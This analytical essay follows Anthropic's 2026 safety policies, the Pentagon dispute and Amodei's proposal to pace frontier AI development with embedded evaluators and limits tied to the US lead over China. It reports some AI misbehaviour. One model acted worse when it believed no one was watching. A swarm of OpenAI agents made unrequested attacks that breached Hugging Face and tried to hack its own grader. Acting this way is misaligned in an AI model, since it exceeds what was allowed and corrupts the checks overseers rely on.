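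Jaan Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic's first funding round, answered the point about money by saying that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds and that ordinary venture capitalists would have backed Anthropic if he had not. He has an obvious interest in thinking so, but later events make it plausible. By February 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, according to The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers*, and OpenAI was raising money at more than $850 billion. Funding on that scale did not depend on a few safety-minded investors, and if Anthropic had not raised its share, some of it would presumably have gone to OpenAI or Google.

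Tallinn conceded more on respectability. He thought investors known to care about safety might have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, and he had hesitated to invest because doing so might signal approval. At least one person turned down the chance to invest partly for that reason. Defenders of working at Anthropic reply that if worried people refuse to build AI, they slow it down only a little and mostly leave the work to people who worry less. This argument is reasonable for a single engineer, but less convincing for seven founders who included some of the field's leading experts on scaling.

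### What rivals copied

Anthropic's best answer to the charge is that it has also changed how its rivals handle safety, and its main example is the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, required Anthropic to adopt stricter safeguards if a model reached a given level of dangerous capability. Each set of safeguards is called an AI Safety Level, after the biosafety levels of laboratories. The third level, ASL-3, deals mainly with models that could help people with modest skills make chemical or biological weapons. The ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic turned on in May 2025, include tighter security against theft of the model and classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers.

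Anthropic (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and that some companies have since added comparable bioweapon classifiers. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies with such a framework.

The order of events fits imitation, but there are other explanations. The idea came at least partly from METR, an outside group that tests models for dangerous abilities, and all three companies employed people who already worried about such abilities. Their shared concern might have produced something similar without Anthropic, though perhaps later. Government pressure better explains why the slower companies followed. Meta took 17 months, and published its framework just before a deadline that it and other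 companies had accepted at an international summit in Seoul. California, New York and the European Union have since passed laws requiring frontier developers to have such frameworks. Williams and Freund say that the companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for these laws. If so, Anthropic may have influenced its rivals most through legislation.

Competition alone works well for fixing faults that customers notice. When a chatbot flatters its users too much or a coding assistant fakes its results, people complain, and the company that fixes the problem first puts pressure on the others. Customers can't tell how well a company protects its models from foreign spies, or whether a model would help a skilled attacker build a weapon. They also can't easily tell whether a model behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei reported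 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests. When researchers altered a test model's internal workings so that it believed no one was evaluating it, its behaviour got worse. If the developer's own tests can miss such a fault, customers are unlikely to punish a company for it.

A race to the top also does nothing about a company that doesn't take part. It raises the average level of safety, but the danger may come from the least safe company.

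### The February 2026 revision

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the old version, it had publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Under version 3.0, it still promises to delay a dangerous model if it is ahead, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

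Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported. Anthropic had also found its thresholds harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but such ambiguous results were unlikely to do so.

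The old commitment was weaker than many people thought. From the second version on, a footnote had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund doubted that the company would ever have paused. They also thought the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission could have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. They disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably, mainly because it added a public list of safety goals and regular Risk Reports, which cover some models used only inside the company. Anthropic also kept its existing ASL-3 protections.

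The revision nevertheless changes who moves first. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and relax them if rivals did not keep up. For its most demanding safeguards, it now starts with a lower standard and raises it if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. If every company adopted this approach, each would wait for the others, and none would set the example that a race to the top needs.

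Conditional promises can still work if companies can check on one another. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' safety measures, and to delay if necessary, when it has "strong evidence" that all those near the frontier can make a strong case that their models are safe. But this promise lapses if even one company holds out, and it applies only to models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. That condition will be hard to meet with OpenAI and Anthropic releasing models on the same day. In another new promise, Anthropic says it will make a "significant effort" to match any better safeguard that a rival introduces at similar cost. This promise applies more widely but does not require a delay. Williams and Freund welcomed it as support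 for a race to the top.

A costly signal is credible because backing down would harm the company that sent it, and for Anthropic that harm turned out to be modest. Some people lost trust in its promises, and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said the company was dropping its "veneer of safety". But customers did not leave in obvious numbers, and Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Anthropic had once hoped its example would lead rivals to strengthen their commitments, but Williams and Freund worried that they would use the change as an excuse to weaken them.

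Only days before, Amodei had said on a podcast, "The pressure to survive economically while also keeping our values is just incredible" (quoted in Savine, *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects*). Critics had long predicted that a safety-minded company at the frontier would face pressure like this.

Anthropic did hold a model back after the revision. In April 2026 it published a 244-page account of Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected partners, because the model was so good at hacking. *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, explains that the aim was to let defenders prepare before others had similar models, and presents this as an unusual step. The decision was a commercial sacrifice, but it limited release, not training, and competitors could read in detail what they had to match.

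### The Pentagon finds another supplier

On the day it published the new policy, Anthropic was in a dispute with the US Defense Department, which wanted to use Claude without the company's restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until that Friday to accept the government's terms. Officials said that if he did not, they might declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make it provide the technology.

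Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, as Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of Americans. Anthropic sued the government.

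Anthropic's refusal did not stop OpenAI from making the deal, but it made the deal more damaging to OpenAI's reputation. Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store charts, and at least one OpenAI employee left for Anthropic. Altman later admitted that the company should not have rushed the announcement and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to DT Next's *For OpenAI's Altman, Anthropic's Amodei competition getting deeply personal*. Customers and staff can reward a refusal they read about in the news, but few of them will notice whether a company runs or skips a safety test.

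Anthropic had argued that week for dropping its pause commitment on the grounds that someone else will step in when a careful company stands aside. The episode supports that argument, yet Anthropic stood aside anyway. A company may reasonably refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, even if refusing prevents nothing, and Anthropic apparently saw military surveillance that way. But it judged a pause in training only by whether pausing would make the world safer. Many of its critics think a company should also refuse to build a catastrophically dangerous model, whatever its rivals are doing. The dispute is an imperfect test of commercial competition, since the customer was a government that could threaten to punish a supplier.

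### Amodei turns to binding rules

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published a month before the revision, Amodei conceded that good examples were not enough. He wrote that the commercial race would make it "increasingly hard to focus on addressing autonomy risks", meaning the risk that AI systems act against their makers' intentions. The worst companies, he added, could endanger everyone even if the best had excellent practices. "I believe the only solution is legislation," he wrote. He wanted to begin with laws that require companies to disclose their safety practices, and to add stronger rules if the evidence called for them.

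Williams and Freund saw a gap here in March. If the problem is collective action, they argued, then by its own logic Anthropic should be pushing harder for strong regulation. Three months later it did. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote that Mythos had shown that the risks were no longer hypothetical, and that it was time to go beyond transparency. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass inspection before they carry passengers. Under his proposal

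- qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain amount of training compute for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three;
- the government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks, with protections against political favouritism;
- developers would have to secure their models against theft and report serious incidents promptly.

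A rule like this solves the problem Anthropic cited as its reason for weakening its own policy, because a company that stops to fix a dangerous model doesn't have to fear that an American rival will release one just as dangerous. It also applies to companies that are indifferent to Anthropic's example.

Max Tegmark, the critic of the entente, told Axios in the spring that the companies had only themselves to blame for the race, because they had spent years stalling regulation when they could have turned their voluntary commitments into law. Amodei, however, wrote in June that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have imposed pointless work and missed the real risks. For that reason, he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks. Critics say that Anthropic worked to weaken the bill, in particular by opposing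 enforcement before any harm had occurred. Amodei now wants that kind of enforcement for frontier models. His explanation is coherent, but the race grew much more intense over the two years that passed.

China plays a smaller part in this record than the critics suggest. Anthropic did not mention it when explaining the February revision. Amodei has used it to argue against stopping AI development altogether, as he did again in January, but not against testing American models. Anthropic also complained in February that American policy had shifted from safety towards competitiveness. Yet in campaigning for chip controls, it had been telling the same officials that AI would decide the balance of power with China. That argument may well have contributed to the shift, though there is no direct evidence.

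Amodei's proposal would let the government block a release, but it leaves a gap because companies also race before they release anything. Altman hurried ChatGPT because of a rumour, and a model that never goes on sale can still help its developer build the next one. Amodei does not say in the essay whether the government could stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. He does allow that the most powerful systems may, perhaps relatively soon, come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, and that governments might then need more aggressive measures.

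## The proposal to slow the frontier, June to December 2026

In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory tests of frontier models, and Anthropic said that a slowdown in AI development could help if its peers joined in and someone could check that they complied. Neither condition held, and Anthropic had cited the lack of coordination in February when it weakened its promise to pause. On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a way to meet both conditions. Under this approach, which Amodei called pacing, companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

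Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned a few days earlier. In a series of social media posts, he accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives by racing to develop the technology, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Amodei agreed in part. He wrote that commercial incentives could set off a race to the bottom and that building AI too fast was reckless, but he still thought Anthropic should build it.

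### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. In 2024 he had played down this effect, known as recursive self-improvement, but he now thought it could make AI systems advance too fast for people to understand and control them.

His other reason was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, had breached the security of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach happened during attacks that nobody had asked for and that were unrelated to the agents' task. The swarm also tried to hack the program that graded its work. It did little damage, but Amodei feared that in six to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network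 of hijacked computers. Anthropic had had milder incidents, and he wanted every frontier company to act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it.

The timetable is Amodei's guess, but the incident is much better evidence of a control problem than Tegmark had in 2024. It moved Amodei closer to Tegmark's view of the danger, though he still believes developers can keep the risk very small if they make the right choices.

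Campaigners asked for a pause in 2023, but Amodei says it made little sense then because nobody could have answered the question "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models give researchers plenty to work on, and he believes that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good reason to think extra time would help researchers more now, but a weaker reason for having dismissed a pause in 2023, because governments could have used the time to write laws and build institutions. Amodei now counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of pacing.

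### Evaluators, companies and governments

A company can take the plan's first step alone. Each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access to its systems, similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished model. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, and he asked governments to require it of the other frontier companies.

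Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why tests of a finished model are not enough. The problem behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so a test just before release could not have caught it. A misaligned model can also do harm inside the company before anyone outside has used it. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit if this view were adopted, but the argument is sound. The argument also addresses a weakness in Amodei's June proposal, which concentrated on stopping dangerous releases.

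Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult and need government support. The United States and other democracies would also try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei summed up the international part as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls" in a sequel published on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

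### Slowing by no more than the lead

An agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones, so Amodei put a limit on the slowdown. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) paraphrases him as saying that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei thought those projects would run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to prevent. Even if the projects avoided those risks, he wrote, they would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

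The race with China therefore determines how far American companies can relax the race among themselves. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that in the same essay Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. He had been asking for most of this since 2025 on military grounds. Under the pacing plan, American companies could also use each month that the controls add to the lead to work on safety.

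Some invented but plausible numbers show how tight the limit is. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and, at full speed, would reach a critical level of capability in 12 months. Chinese companies would then reach it in 18 months.

| American speed | Americans arrive after | Extra time gained | Chinese companies arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 12 months | none | 6 months later |
| Two-thirds | 18 months | 6 months | at the same time |
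| Half | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months earlier |
| One-third | 36 months | 24 months | 18 months earlier |

The Americans would need a 12-month lead to gain a year without falling behind, or China would have to delay by six months as well. Gaining two years would require a 24-month lead or a Chinese delay of 18 months. Anthropic's July estimate of the lead is shorter than both, so the extra year or two depends on the longer lead the company hopes for by 2028 or on an agreement with Beijing.

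The example may understate how much American companies could slow down, because it assumes that Chinese companies would keep their speed. If Chinese companies owe much of their progress to copying American models, as Anthropic says, they would have less to copy and would slow down too. But the example also assumes that the Americans can use up their whole lead. That would leave the two countries level just as AI became most dangerous, which is the race between equals that Amodei wants to avoid, so the Americans would have to keep some of their lead. Amodei also writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead, which can be true only if China slows down as well, whether by agreement or because it lacks chips and models to copy.

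Parrack is more optimistic in an October analysis for Forethought, a research organisation, and concludes that the United States can slow frontier AI development without falling behind because it has roughly nine times as much compute as China. This works only if a country can use extra compute to progress faster. With far more chips, it can run more experiments and train larger models, and once AI does most of the research, it can also run many more AI researchers. It could then slow down somewhat and stay ahead, or let a rival come close and then speed up to widen its lead again.

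Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* had made a related argument about ordinary safety rules. It estimated that they would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2%, while the United States had a tenfold advantage in compute. A delay of a year or two would affect it far more. The main objection to relying on the compute ratio is that nine times the compute has so far produced a lead of well under a year. National totals also include chips that are serving customers, which a company cannot easily move to research in an emergency. Pacing uses up the lead in models but not the lead in chips, which supports Parrack's conclusion. The United States would still have the means to respond if it could tell in time that China was catching up. That may be difficult, because neither country can see all of the other's unreleased models.

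### Beijing's answer

China's commerce ministry dismissed Amodei's essay within two days as a Cold War script. Lizzi Lee, a China analyst, saw a conflict between seeking China's cooperation and restricting its access to chips. The offer is unattractive to Beijing because China would help slow AI down while the United States worked to keep China behind.

Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he doubts that a large American lead would make anyone safer. He writes that China could see such a lead as a sign that its chance to act was running out. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable. He also objects that Amodei fears AI could escape human control, yet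 assumes it would keep obeying whichever state was ahead.

Amodei's position has some historical support. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, and the superpowers still signed arms control treaties. But the main treaties limiting their missiles came after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up, and Amodei does not want China to catch up.

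Peter Salib, a law professor, took up this problem in October. He assumes that China will not accept permanent second place. It would have little reason to sign an agreement that froze the American lead, and good reason to cheat if it did sign. Yet if it expected to catch up without an agreement, it would have little reason to sign anything. Salib concludes that a deal needs both pressure on China and terms that bind both sides. Chip controls could supply the pressure, but they work as a bargaining tool only if China can earn relief from them. If the United States intends to keep the controls whatever China does, they may preserve the American lead without making an agreement more likely.

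### Washington's answer

President Trump objected that slowing down would help China, and he posted repeatedly about winning the AI race. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, took his side. Amodei's limit answers this objection in principle, because a slowdown smaller than the lead does not put China in front, but someone has to measure the lead. Estimates already vary by several months, and a government that dislikes the idea of a slowdown can always say that the lead is too small to allow one.

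Amodei discussed China again in the November essay, arguing that the United States had other ways to restrain it and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei backed three bills to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

Another complaint was that the plan left too much to the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a race driven by commercial incentives was dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it. The company had recently had two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public, with talk of a $30 trillion potential market. In a newsletter the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he noted that Amodei was very concerned about the danger, but not enough to delay the share sale. He also rejected the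 comparison with banks, arguing that bank supervisors are effective only when the government can impose serious penalties.

Karpf is right about penalties. Amodei asks governments to make evaluators compulsory, but that is not enough unless the law also penalizes companies that ignore them. The share sale is also awkward for Amodei, because it funds a faster race and brings in shareholders who may resent delay. It does not prove that he is insincere, since a company that stopped raising money while its rivals continued would soon have little influence over the pace.

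Antitrust law is another obstacle, because it generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, and an agreement to improve models more slowly could look like such a restriction. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse", though they want safety talks to go ahead under a suitable structure. Their suspicion is reasonable, since companies allowed to discuss how fast to develop models could use those discussions to protect their profits or shut out newcomers. A law that set the same limits for every company would avoid most of the problem, because rivals would not have to negotiate them with each other.

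### What the companies did

Other executives responded warmly to the September essay. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company was considering slowing down. OpenAI had delayed its Astra model the week before to strengthen its safeguards.

On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed a voluntary White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among the accord's subjects. These measures check how companies build AI but do not limit how fast they build it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White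 House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that a team from METR, the outside testing group, had begun work with employee-like access. The team's six members have company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

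The first results came three weeks later, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

A companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable safety reason, though a company protecting trade secrets would give the same one. As long as the companies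 are racing, each has most reason to hide the facts that would show outsiders how fast AI is improving itself, so a rival deciding whether to slow down cannot see the evidence available to METR's staff.

### A 14-day wait and a six-week delay

In the November essay, Amodei proposed writing pacing into law. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and allow for pacing the frontier more generally. He wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Democrats had just won control of Congress, and calls for new restrictions were growing.

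Anthropic has itself adopted a shorter version of the speed limit as an experiment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to improve the capabilities of later models. Amodei's proposed law would require 60 to 90 days, according to Reuters reporting cited in *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was scathing about the 14-day wait. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to about 50. After the second essay, he thought Amodei's proposed speed was closer to 85, and he thinks the driver needs to stop. He optimistically assumes that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of recursive self-improvement and the point of greatest danger.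 Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, which is close to the extra time Amodei wants but much longer than the lead he thinks democracies can safely use up. The real delay would be shorter in either case, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait.

Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to secure the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision. Unlike the limits on Mythos in April, this measure delayed training, which is closer to what pacing requires. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.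 By that standard the delay is a real sacrifice, though outsiders cannot verify when training would otherwise have begun. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day he disclosed the delay, less than two weeks after the company went public, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of how patient shareholders will be with longer delays.

Amodei acknowledged a tension in Anthropic's strategy, because a leading company has more influence over other companies' safety practices but "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic was inducing its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that the safety gains did not justify this if even the best company's safety work was inadequate. He noted that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still lead on safety, though with less influence.

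Model releases did not slow that autumn. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and on 18 November Google released its fourth model in seven weeks, by the count of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Developers had probably done much of the work on these models before Amodei's September essay, so the releases are a poor test of whether the essay changed anyone's plans. Anthropic's postponed training run should not affect releases until 2027. Still, by early December there was little public sign that any frontier company had slowed down, apart from Anthropic's own measures and OpenAI's delay of Astra, which came before the essay.

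Progress with China was also modest. Trump and Xi Jinping had planned to meet on 24 September, and the state visit produced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline can help after something goes wrong, but it does not limit what either country builds. On 7 December, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause in frontier development only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, and warned against the United States delaying alone. A week earlier, Amodei had called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". The statements are compatible if he doubts anyone can negotiate such a freeze, and the two governments have not yet shown that they could verify one.
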